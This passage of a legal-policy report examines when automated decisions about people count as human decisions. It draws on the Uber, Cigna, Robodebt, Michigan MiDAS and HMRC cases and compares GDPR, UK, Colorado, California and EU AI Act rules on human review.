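Uber also received the largest penalty so far for automated decisions about workers. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection regulator fined the company €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022, and for not telling them enough about it. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. A French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took the complaints to the French regulator, the CNIL. The Dutch regulator handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

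According to the Dutch regulator, Uber's software deactivated accounts on two grounds:

- **Suspected fraud.** The software blocked the account temporarily. Reuters reports that suspicion could arise when the systems concluded that a driver had taken unnecessary detours to raise the fare, or had accepted trips without intending to complete them.
- **Low customer ratings.** The software blocked the account temporarily, and if the ratings stayed low, permanently.

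The Amsterdam district court had looked for lasting consequences in 2021, but the regulators considered what happens during the block. The French regulator, the CNIL, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these decisions significantly affect drivers because a driver with a blocked account can't take rides or earn money. This seems the better approach, partly because a driver who rents his car still has to pay for it while he can't work.

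Uber disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and became permanent only after human review. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes a company statement that the regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The regulator agrees that the violations have stopped.

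If Uber's records show that an employee confirmed each permanent removal, that would not settle whether the removals were lawful. The court hearing the appeal would still have to consider what the employee had looked at and whether she could have reached a different conclusion, the same question that arose in 2023. Uber's reported denial also leaves the temporary blocks largely unaddressed. The claim that they were brief disputes their effect, which is a separate condition from whether a person was involved.

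Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year of the period and one of the two grounds, so it isn't a total, and PPC Land notes that the regulator hasn't published one. The number of drivers affected is relevant to the size of the fine, but not to whether those 126 decisions were automated or how much each driver lost.

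The regulator calculated the fine from Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for such violations, or about €1.78 billion here, and Uber's came to 1.85%. Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision when the European Data Protection Board published its summary on 8 October 2026.

### Fifty claims in ten seconds

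Some operators have a qualified person approve each output, but so quickly that it is unclear what the person can be checking. In March 2023, ProPublica described this practice at Cigna, a large American health insurer. A Cigna program checked whether the company would pay for the tests and treatments on a claim, given the diagnosis. If it would not, a company doctor could reject the claim, and doctors signed off rejections in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing off fifty took ten seconds.

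Internal documents that ProPublica obtained showed that doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes per claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the program was a simple code-matching tool that used no artificial intelligence and sped up payment to doctors for common, relatively inexpensive procedures. It also said it reviewed these claims after treatment, so a rejection did not stop a patient from getting care.

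These points about the technology and the stakes are fair, but we learn little from them about what the doctors did. None of the four tests depends on whether the program uses artificial intelligence. A patient who has already had the medical test is spared one kind of harm, but she may now have to pay for the test.

The GDPR did not apply to Cigna's American patients, and the controversy in the United States was about state insurance laws that require a doctor to review certain rejections. The practice is still a good test of the concept because Cigna's doctors were competent and had the authority to approve a claim, which is most of what the regulators ask for. According to ProPublica, they lacked the time to look at the patient's records, so they could not have considered anything beyond the mismatch. Under the EU guidelines or the ICO's draft, these decisions would be solely automated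 even though a doctor signed them.

If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, signing fifty denials as a batch saves a doctor from reading files when most would get the same answer. But one of the fifty patients may have a second condition that justifies the test, and another's clinic may have entered the wrong code. An insurer confident that such cases don't matter could drop the signature, which suggests to the patient that a doctor has considered her case, and say that it applies the rule automatically.

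### A score, a confirm button and a cut-off

Human review can also fail because the reviewer has too little information. A loan officer may have plenty of time and full authority to approve or refuse an application, but see only a score, say 540 out of 1,000. If the score reflects a default by someone else with the applicant's name, she can't tell. All four tests require her to consider more than the score, so she would fail them even if she spent an hour on each application.

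Giving the reviewer a link to the full file might not solve the problem, because the ICO requires her to take the data into account, not just have access to it. An operator can easily check whether she opened the file, since most case-handling software records which documents a user has opened.

Suppose the reviewer sees everything but has only a button marked "confirm". She has no authority, so the decision is solely automated however well she understands it. More commonly, a reviewer has an override button that is difficult to use. If she has to write a page of reasons and get a manager's approval for each override, while confirming takes one click, she has formal authority but good reasons not to use it. A target of no more than 2% overrides restricts her further, because after the second override in 100 files she may only confirm.

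Some reviewers can change a decision in only one direction. For example, a lender's software might approve good applications automatically and send every proposed refusal to an officer, who can turn it into an approval. The approvals are solely automated, since she has no say in them. But she has all the authority over refusals that applicants could want, so it seems right to treat those as human decisions, provided that she reads the files.

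A risk manager decides that the bank will refuse everyone who scores below 600, and the software refuses an applicant she has never heard of, who scored 598. The ICO says that designing or building a system isn't meaningful involvement, because it happens long before the decision and can't alter a particular outcome. By that reasoning, the manager's involvement doesn't count either.

However, the ICO makes an exception when a person sets a simple rule and the system merely applies it. It treats that decision as the person's. Its example is a shop that decides which payment cards to accept. The exception is harmless for payment cards, but much of public administration also consists of applying fixed rules. A benefits agency whose detector applies a fixed rule about the gap between reported and declared income could argue that the detector doesn't decide anything, because an official chose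 the rule. The Dutch regulator, by contrast, treats computer-calculated tax assessments as automated decisions.

The ICO probably doesn't intend the exception to reach so far. It lists decisions about tax liabilities, fines and benefits among those with a legal effect, and it says that the automated provisions require some evaluation or analysis of personal information. The shop's rule evaluates the card rather than the customer. But comparing two income figures is analysis, though very simple, and the draft doesn't make clear how simple a rule has to be to qualify. An operator that can describe its system as a simple rule wouldn't need even a token reviewer to avoid the provisions. The final guidance would be better if the exception covered only rules that don't assess the individual.

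### Why a token reviewer pays

The law attaches duties to solely automated decisions, and sometimes forbids them. If a nominal human removes those duties, an operator gains by adding one. Suppose a lender turns down 100,000 applications a year and its staff cost €30 an hour. It has three options:

| Option | Staff time | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| An officer studies every refusal for 15 minutes | 25,000 hours | €750,000 |
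| The lender admits that the refusals are automated, and 2% of applicants ask for a 30-minute review | 1,000 hours | €30,000 |
| An employee confirms every refusal in two seconds | about 56 hours | about €1,700 |

The figures are invented, but the order is likely to be the same for any operator with many cases. The token reviewer is by far the cheapest, and if nobody looks closely, she has the same legal effect as the officer who costs €750,000. This puts competitors who take the requirement seriously at a disadvantage. She is also the worst of the three for applicants, who get neither a careful decision nor the review that 2,000 of them would have requested if the lender had told them the truth.

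The law can weaken the incentive to add a human reviewer just to avoid legal duties by applying some of those duties to decisions that a person makes with substantial help from a program. Australia has done this for disclosure. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) explains that, from 10 December 2026, organisations must describe certain uses of computer programs in their privacy policies. The duty can apply when a program is a key factor in a person's decision, so adding a reviewer does not by itself exempt a company.

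An earlier draft of California's regulations took a similar approach, covering technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that the person uses as a key factor. The privacy agency dropped this in 2025, and coverage then depended on whether a human was involved. The narrower rule spares businesses that use software only as an aid. It also gives businesses a much stronger incentive to appear to meet the three-part definition of human involvement.

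The Australian solution is easier to defend for cheap duties, such as adding a paragraph to a privacy policy, than for expensive ones. If people had a right to a fresh review of every decision that a spreadsheet had influenced, operators would spend a lot of money reviewing decisions that a careful person had already made. For the more expensive duties, the law will probably still need to distinguish between human and automated decisions, and so will need a test for telling them apart.

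### Humanwashing

Critics of token review sometimes call it humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, because the operator presents a computer's decision as a person's by putting a person's name on it. (Other writers use the word for making machines seem human.) The critics object partly to the loss of legal protection. But a patient who gets a letter from a doctor will also tend to assume that the doctor had a reason, and may not appeal. When an error comes to light, the operator can blame the employee who approved the decision, even though it gave her only 1.2 seconds to review the case.

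Another worry is that operators can learn from the tests what to imitate. An operator can send its reviewers on a training course, put an override button on the screen and log every confirmation with a name and a time. It would then have a document for almost every row of the table above, even though its reviewers might not read the files.

Defenders of the present law reply, with good evidence, that courts look at the substance of human involvement. The 2017 guidelines explicitly rule out fabricated involvement. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not accept a procedure that required two people to agree as sufficient. After *SCHUFA*, having a person at the end of the process may not be enough if she nearly always follows the score.

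The reply seems correct as a description of the law, but it is less reassuring to someone who has just lost an account. The Uber drivers lost in the first court and had to appeal. The CNIL received the French drivers' complaint in 2020, and the fine followed in 2026. Cigna's patients could learn how long the doctors took because reporters had obtained internal documents. Usually, the operator classifies its own decisions, nobody objects, and the classification stands.

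The outcome therefore depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. The Amsterdam court expected Uber to show that its reviewers were qualified and had done real work, and Uber couldn't. The drivers would probably have lost if they had had to prove the opposite, since they had never met anyone from the team in Kraków. German consumers have run into this difficulty where courts require them to show how a bank used their score. An operator that relies on human involvement to avoid its duties already has the logs, staffing figures and training records, so requiring the operator to produce them is reasonable.

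The ICO's advice to keep a record of how the reviewer was involved would help if the record is detailed enough. A timestamp and the word "approved" could come from either a careful review or a careless one. A record is harder to fake if it shows which documents the reviewer opened and for how long, and includes a sentence about the claimant that could not have come from the system's output. Some operators will decide that keeping such records for 100,000 cases is too much trouble and admit that their decisions are automated. If the law allows this, the people concerned may well be better off, because they will at least know that nobody has looked at their case yet.

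## When the law allows a decision with no human in it

An operator that admits its decisions are automated must still check whether the law allows them. Legislators have taken four approaches. EU data protection law forbids solely automated decisions, with three exceptions, while British law now permits most of them if the operator provides safeguards. Colorado's new statute imposes duties when software materially influences a decision, whether or not a person takes part. Other laws require a human to make particular decisions, such as closing a courier's account.

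### Three exceptions to a European ban

Article 22(2) of the GDPR lifts the restriction on solely automated decisions in three cases:

- **Contract.** The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the operator.
- **Law.** EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- **Consent.** The person has explicitly agreed to it.

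Article 22(3) requires an operator that relies on contract or consent to at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. It doesn't cover decisions that a law authorises, for which the authorising law itself must provide the safeguards. A benefits agency that cuts payments at once, as in version (d) of the benefits example, therefore needs a law that authorises the cuts, but that law need not contain the same three rights. Dutch law has a fairly general exemption for automated decisions that involve no profiling. It applies if the operator needs the decisions to meet a legal obligation or carry out a public task, and takes suitable measures to protect people.

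Article 22(4) is stricter about sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnicity, religion or trade union membership. Even where one of the exceptions applies, the operator can't base the decision on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to its use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. The operator must also have safeguards in place.

The GDPR allows a decision with no human in it if the person consents, but the consent must be freely given. A loan applicant who must tick a box to be considered at all has little choice. Her consent means more if the bank lets her choose between an instant answer from the software and an answer from a loan officer in three days, but then the bank has to employ the loan officer.

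Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22(1) is a ban. It gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, which sounds like something a person has to assert. Suppose a lender's software refuses 100,000 applicants and 2,000 of them object. If people have to invoke the right, the lender has only those 2,000 cases to deal with, but if Article 22(1) is a ban, all 100,000 refusals are unlawful unless an exception applies.

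The wording favours reading the rule as a right that a person must invoke, and so does its place in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, right after the right to object. But the consent exception makes little sense on that reading, because there would be no reason to require a person's explicit consent if her silence were enough. The EU's data protection authorities treated the rule as a ban in their 2017 guidelines. In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice agreed that it is a prohibition in principle, which the person affected does not have to invoke.

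### Could a person have done it instead?

The ban's scope depends largely on what "necessary" means in the contract exception. Under the narrow interpretation in the 2017 guidelines, an automated decision isn't necessary if the operator could reach the same goal by effective and less intrusive means.

In the last section's example, having an officer study every refusal cost a lender €750,000 a year. That expense doesn't make the software strictly necessary, because people could do the work. But on that strict reading the exception would almost never apply, since people can take nearly any decision if the operator hires enough of them. The guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to remove the irrelevant ones. They don't specify how expensive the human alternative has to be before software counts as necessary.

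The European Commission tried to settle this in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that it proposed in November 2025. Under the proposal, an operator could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the same decision. The Commission's explanation, which appears as recital 38 in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), adds that an operator with several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one. This test compares automated solutions only with each other, not with a decision made by a person.

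The recital also presents the rule as a permission, with solely automated decisions allowed when certain conditions are met. "Forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" are logically equivalent, but courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might be more generous about the conditions of a permission.

The Commission said it did not intend the package to weaken protections, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate from June. That is hard to accept for this change because, on the strict reading of "necessary", a lender that fails the test today would pass it under the Commission's version without changing its software.

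The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, seem to have dropped the proposed changes to Article 22 early. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a Council draft that appeared to have removed them in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) gives the presidency's June list of the GDPR simplifications still in its text, and none of them concerns automated decisions. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Neither Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions Article 22 among the changes, so the proposed changes to it have probably stayed out.

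The European Parliament has yet to take a position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects it to do so in February, after which it can start negotiating with the Council. Those negotiations could still bring back the Commission's version. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports, citing the privacy group noyb, that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have favoured looser digital rules, the centre-left wants to keep the present ones, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. Until Parliament and Council agree, Article 22 applies as it stands.

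### Britain's permission

Britain has gone further than the Commission proposed. Since 5 February 2026, British operators have not needed an exception for most solely automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. Article 22A defines the terms, including the test of meaningful human involvement, and Articles 22B to 22D set out the rules.

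Article 22B restricts two kinds of significant decision. The first is a decision that rests even partly on sensitive data. An operator can automate it fully on one of two conditions:

- The person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the personal data behind the decision, including the data that isn't sensitive.
- The decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it, and the use of the sensitive data is also necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

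A commercial lender would struggle to meet the second condition, because it is hard to argue that the public has a substantial interest in whether one applicant gets a car loan.

The other restriction concerns "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes, such as preventing crime or dealing with an emergency, for which the Act lets organisations use personal data without weighing their interests against the individual's. An organisation that relies on one of these purposes can't also fully automate the decision. This seems sensible, since otherwise nobody would have considered the individual's interests, either in general or in her own case.

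For all other significant decisions, the operator needs only an ordinary lawful basis for using the data and the safeguards in Article 22C. It must give the person information about the decisions and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards closely resemble the rights in the GDPR. The main difference is that a French lender has to establish that its automated decisions fall under an exception before the system goes live, whereas a British lender can start and deal with objections as they come in.

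Article 22D allows a government minister to change these rules by regulation, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament. The minister can add to the four safeguards but can't remove any of them. However, she can also declare that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful, and that certain decisions do or do not have a significant effect. If a future minister declared that confirming a batch of refusals was meaningful involvement, the lender could stop offering safeguards for those refusals even though Article 22C hadn't changed. She could also use the power to declare that the involvement of the sham reviewers described in the last section isn't meaningful.

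The police version of the rule covers only decisions with an adverse effect. The police can withhold the safeguards, for example to avoid warning a suspect, if a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and is meaningfully involved in doing so. The rule for the intelligence services is much weaker, because it treats a decision as "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A 14-day veto like the one in version (c) of the benefits example would take a decision outside that definition, even if no officer ever opened a file.

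### Duties that remain when a person takes part

An operator can escape the European and British rules by adding a person to the decision. Colorado's SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely avoids this weakness because it applies to software that materially influences a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a home or a loan. The operator must disclose that it uses such software. If the decision goes against someone, the operator must also explain the software's role and let them correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision. A court order limits the state's enforcement of the statute.

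A lender in Colorado gains little by paying an employee to confirm every refusal in two seconds, because the software still influences the decision and the same duties apply. But the lender has a reason to play down that influence. It might say that the score was one of 30 facts on the loan officer's screen.

Hiding the score from some of the officers would test how much it affects their decisions. Suppose that officers who see a poor score refuse 60% of otherwise average applicants, and officers who don't see it refuse 20% of similar ones. The score then accounts for two thirds of the first group's refusals, whatever the other 29 facts are. Only the lender can run this experiment, and it may not want to know the result.

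California's privacy regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people about it in advance and let them opt out and have the decision made another way. This may be stronger than the European right to human intervention, because people can opt out before they receive an unfavourable decision.

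The opt-out may be rare in practice, because a business doesn't have to offer one if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who knows how to assess the decision and can overturn it. The business chooses which to offer, and appeals may be less work because only people who dislike their result will appeal. An opt-out requires a second process for everyone who asks, before anyone knows how the software would have decided.

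Most businesses will probably offer the appeal, because it is cheaper. The regulations also waive the opt-out for some hiring decisions and for allocating work and pay, if the software works for the business's purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

### Decisions reserved for a person

Some laws prohibit software from making certain decisions. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account or contract of someone who works through a platform, or any other equally harmful decision. The directive protects the self-employed as well as employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

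Naming the decisions avoids much of the argument in the Uber cases about whether a short block has a significant effect. Even a two-day block counts as a suspension, so a person has to make the decision. There is no exception for consent or contract, so a driver can't sign the protection away when he joins. The drawback is that the platform needs someone on duty at all hours. If a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning, the platform can't let software block the driver, even for the few hours until the office opens.

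California's SB 947, a 2026 bill on workplace software, is similar but covers dismissal and discipline by employers generally. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions, and one that relies mainly on the system's output must have a person investigate independently. The second rule matters because a manager who reads "12 late arrivals" on a dashboard and signs a dismissal has formally made the decision without finding out whether the clock was wrong.

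Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a binding policy for federal departments that took effect in 2019, sorts decisions into four levels by their likely impact. At levels I and II, where the effects are small or moderate and probably reversible, a system can decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse, people must intervene at set points and a person must make the final decision. A department determines the level by answering a questionnaire about its own project. This is practical, but a department that wants to avoid hiring officers has some incentive to understate the impact.

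Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated administrative acts only if a legal provision permits them and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. For example, if everyone who lives in a street and owns a car is entitled to a parking permit, a program can issue the permits, provided a law allows it to. But if the authority has to weigh residents' sleep against a festival's value to the town, an official must decide whether to allow the festival.

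Section 35a restrains agencies more than parliaments, since a later statute can make an exception. German tax and social security law have their own versions, which allow full automation unless something about the individual case calls for an official. An authority that uses automation must also consider relevant facts that a person reports and the program would have missed. A claimant who writes "my employer reported the wrong month" in a comment box should therefore get an official's attention, if the agency has designed its form to flag such comments.

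All of these rules are only as strong as the tests of human involvement in the previous section.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, headed "Human oversight", requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. People sometimes mistake it for another law on when a decision can be made with no human in it. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding on public benefits, assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants.

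Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, does not generally require a person to act before an output takes effect. It may be enough that an officer can reverse a benefit reduction or switch off a detector that has started to go wrong, so the Act is compatible with a human on the loop. Remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, has a stricter rule. The deployer generally may not act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. There is no such rule for credit or benefits. A lender that satisfies Article 14 must still comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, and a program that only applies fixed rules written by people will usually fall outside the AI Act.

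The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which the Council adopted on 29 June, postponed them. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include those above, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

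### One refused loan under four laws

A woman applies online for a loan. The lender's software gives her a score of 598, two points below the cut-off, and immediately rejects her application. It uses her income, debts and payment history, but no sensitive data.

In the EU, the refusal is a solely automated decision with a significant effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The lender will probably rely on the contract exception, and whether it succeeds depends on how strictly a court reads "necessary". The lender's legal position would be safer if it had offered her a human decision and she had chosen the software. Under national rules implementing the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which apply from 20 November 2026, she can also obtain human intervention if the lender used automated processing to assess her creditworthiness,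 even if an employee made the final decision.

A British lender can refuse an applicant with no human involved, as long as it provides the four safeguards. A Colorado lender can too, and from January it must give the applicant an explanation and a chance to have the decision reconsidered.

California's regulations list lending among the significant decisions, but the privacy act they implement exempts personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. The exemption covers much of what a bank knows about a loan applicant. The applicant may therefore have no right to opt out or appeal under the regulations, although federal credit law still entitles her to the main reasons if the bank refuses the loan.

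| Law | Can software alone refuse her? | What she can ask for | If a loan officer properly considers her file first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Only under an exception | Human intervention, a hearing for her views, a way to contest | Article 22 no longer applies, but the consumer credit rules do |
| UK | Yes | Much the same, plus information about the decision | The safeguards no longer apply |
| California, from 2027 | Yes | An opt-out or a human appeal, unless federal law covers the data | The regulations no longer apply |
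| Colorado, from 2027 | Yes | An explanation, correction of wrong data, reconsideration | The duties remain if the score materially influenced the officer |

The assumption that the lender used no sensitive data could easily be wrong. Many lenders now read an applicant's bank statements, which may show union dues, payments to a clinic or donations to a church. If the software counts these payments, even as ordinary spending, the decision may rest partly on sensitive data. The British lender would then need her explicit consent to the use of everything in the file, and a lender in the EU would also need explicit consent for the sensitive part. A careful lender would remove such entries before the software calculates a score.

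### Should the rules be looser?

Supporters of looser rules say that operators need to know in advance whether their systems are lawful. Under the present GDPR, a lender may build a system, run it for years and then learn from a court that it was never "necessary". The Commission says it wants to change Article 22 to provide legal certainty. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the Council for moving much of the wider GDPR reform into recitals, which can influence how courts interpret a law but aren't binding.

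Applicants can also benefit from automation. Most would rather have an answer in a minute than in three days, and people who get the loan have little reason to care whether a person approved it. The best argument for loosening the rule, though, seems to be that a strict ban encourages operators to add token human reviewers.

Opponents reply that the Commission's change would let operators create their own exception. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, argues that if necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, automation becomes lawful simply because the business model relies on it. She works for EDRi, which campaigns against the change, but the text of recital 38 supports her point. A lender could choose not to employ loan officers and then say that its contracts require software.

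She also disputes that the change would make the law more certain. Companies have spent years adapting to the present rules, and a new necessity test would probably have to go through the courts again.

Opponents also worry that safeguards help only the people who use them. Suppose a lender rejects 100,000 applicants, 3,000 of them wrongly, and 2,000 of the 100,000 ask for a review. If people ask at random, reviewers will see about 60 of the wrongly rejected applications. Even if wrongly rejected applicants are ten times as likely to ask as the others, reviewers will see only about 470. The remaining 2,500 or so wrongly rejected applicants will go without the loan despite the safeguards.

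A ban would help those 2,500 only if the lender replaced its software with people who read the files and caught the mistakes. If it just hired someone to press "confirm", the 2,500 would be no better off, and the 470 might lose their right to a review. The strict rule is therefore worth keeping where regulators can check what reviewers do, and where a wrong decision is hard to undo. For an ordinary loan, it would be reasonable to drop the necessity test for lenders that offer every applicant a human decision at the start, at the same price and within a few days. The Commission's proposal does not include this condition.

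## What happened when governments let systems act on people directly

Australia, the US state of Michigan and the UK have each run a large programme that resembled version (c) or (d) of the benefits example. All three compared one set of records with another to find people who had received too much, then stopped payments or demanded money before anyone had confirmed that the comparison was right. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did similar damage even though officials took part throughout, so the lack of a human in the loop can't fully explain the harm.

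### Australia's averaged incomes

Australia's welfare agency ran a debt recovery scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, from July 2015 to November 2019. It looked for people who had reported less income to the agency than their employers had reported to the tax office. The scheme pursued overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a regulator's overview of the later inquiry.

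Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures were usually annual totals. The scheme therefore assumed that people had earned the total in equal fortnightly amounts, a method known as income averaging.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. The system spreads her A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so it counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$150 (a simplified version of the real rules), the system calculates that she was overpaid A$425 each time and gives her a debt of A$5,525. Averaging also understates her income in the first half of the year, but she claimed nothing then, so this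 doesn't reduce the debt.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert witness to the inquiry explains that many people on benefits have earnings that vary, and that students are especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

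Before Robodebt, a compliance officer would normally have looked into a mismatch and could have asked the employer for payslips. Under the scheme, the claimant received a letter telling her to confirm or correct the tax office's figure online. If she didn't answer, the system used the average. It could also use the average if she truthfully confirmed that she had earned A$26,000 but didn't enter the amounts for each fortnight. Unlike in version (c), the claimant herself had to stop a wrong result, and she might need payslips from five years earlier to do it.

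The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

Some claimants appealed and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions rejected averaging while the scheme was running. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the agency kept using the formula for everyone else. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The following year it reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records.

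The Royal Commission, a public inquiry under the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the Robodebt scheme was "neither fair nor legal", in a passage the prime minister quoted when he released the report (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The inquiry heard that officials had ignored advice about whether the scheme was lawful. It also linked at least three suicides to the scheme.

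A class action settlement in 2020 refunded the money and added A$112 million in compensation, or about A$280 for each of 400,000 people. Claimants appealed after the inquiry uncovered new evidence, and the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. A court approved this second settlement in June 2026, bringing the cost to the government to more than A$2.4 billion (SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026)). If about 125,000 people share the A$475 million, they will get an average of A$3,800 each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government plans to exempt these payments from tax and from the income test for benefits, which might otherwise have counted them as income and reduced people's benefits.

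### What Michigan's 93% measures

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud. The system compared people's claims with other records, including the wages that employers reported each quarter, and sent claimants a questionnaire if the figures didn't match. According to the claimants' account, which a federal appeals court set out in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), they had ten days to answer, and many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because their benefits had ended. By the same account, MiDAS could treat a failure to answer as proof of fraud.

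Michigan law set the penalty for fraud at 400% of the overpayment, and the agency said it could not lower the penalty by itself. Someone whom MiDAS accused of taking US$1,000 too much could therefore owe US$5,000 before interest. The state collected these debts by seizing tax refunds and taking money from people's wages.

The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93% error rate, comes from a state review of 22,427 fraud findings, of which the agency judged 20,965 not to be fraud. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), so the review covered about 42% of them. The reviewed cases were those the computer had decided by itself, as the Associated Press (2017) explains. The figure therefore excludes cases in which staff took part, and it doesn't measure how often MiDAS was wrong when it found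 no fraud.

The agency later finished reviewing more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty but hadn't appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or roughly 70% (WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017)). The 70% better estimates how often the agency's fraud findings were wrong overall, while the 93% better estimates how often they were wrong when no one had checked them. None of the people in those 44,000 cases had appealed, so the number of appeals would have been a poor guide to the number of errors.

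The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and said that trained staff now made them. But a lawyer at the Sugar Law Center told Michigan Public (2016) that the state was still deciding fraud cases automatically.

The agency began refunding more than US$20.8 million in 2017. Claimants also sued for damages, and Michigan's Supreme Court held in 2019 that they had filed in time. In 2022 it held that they could seek money from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. That led to a US$20 million settlement after claimants had waited nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

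### Flights as evidence of emigration

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but some move abroad without telling HMRC. In 2024 HMRC started using Home Office travel data to look for them. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what happened when HMRC expanded the search a year later.

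The Home Office looked for claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Its data covered only flights and came mainly from the passenger details that airlines send before departure, which showed that someone had planned to fly but not whether they had flown. A person who cancelled a holiday, or flew out and took the ferry home, could look like an emigrant. So could someone from Northern Ireland who returned through the Republic and crossed the land border. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* describes a family who booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023, couldn't go because of a serious illness, and received the letter from HMRC two years later.

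In the pilot, experienced staff first checked HMRC's payroll records for signs that the claimant was still working in Britain. But those staff weren't available in time for the August 2025 rollout, and HMRC considered the check too difficult for the temporary workers it used instead. At a workshop in May, employees agreed to move the check to the end of the process, without a formal risk assessment. HMRC suspended each payment as soon as it opened an enquiry, so the first letter parents received said the money had already stopped. Most parents probably also got a 14-page form with 73 questions.

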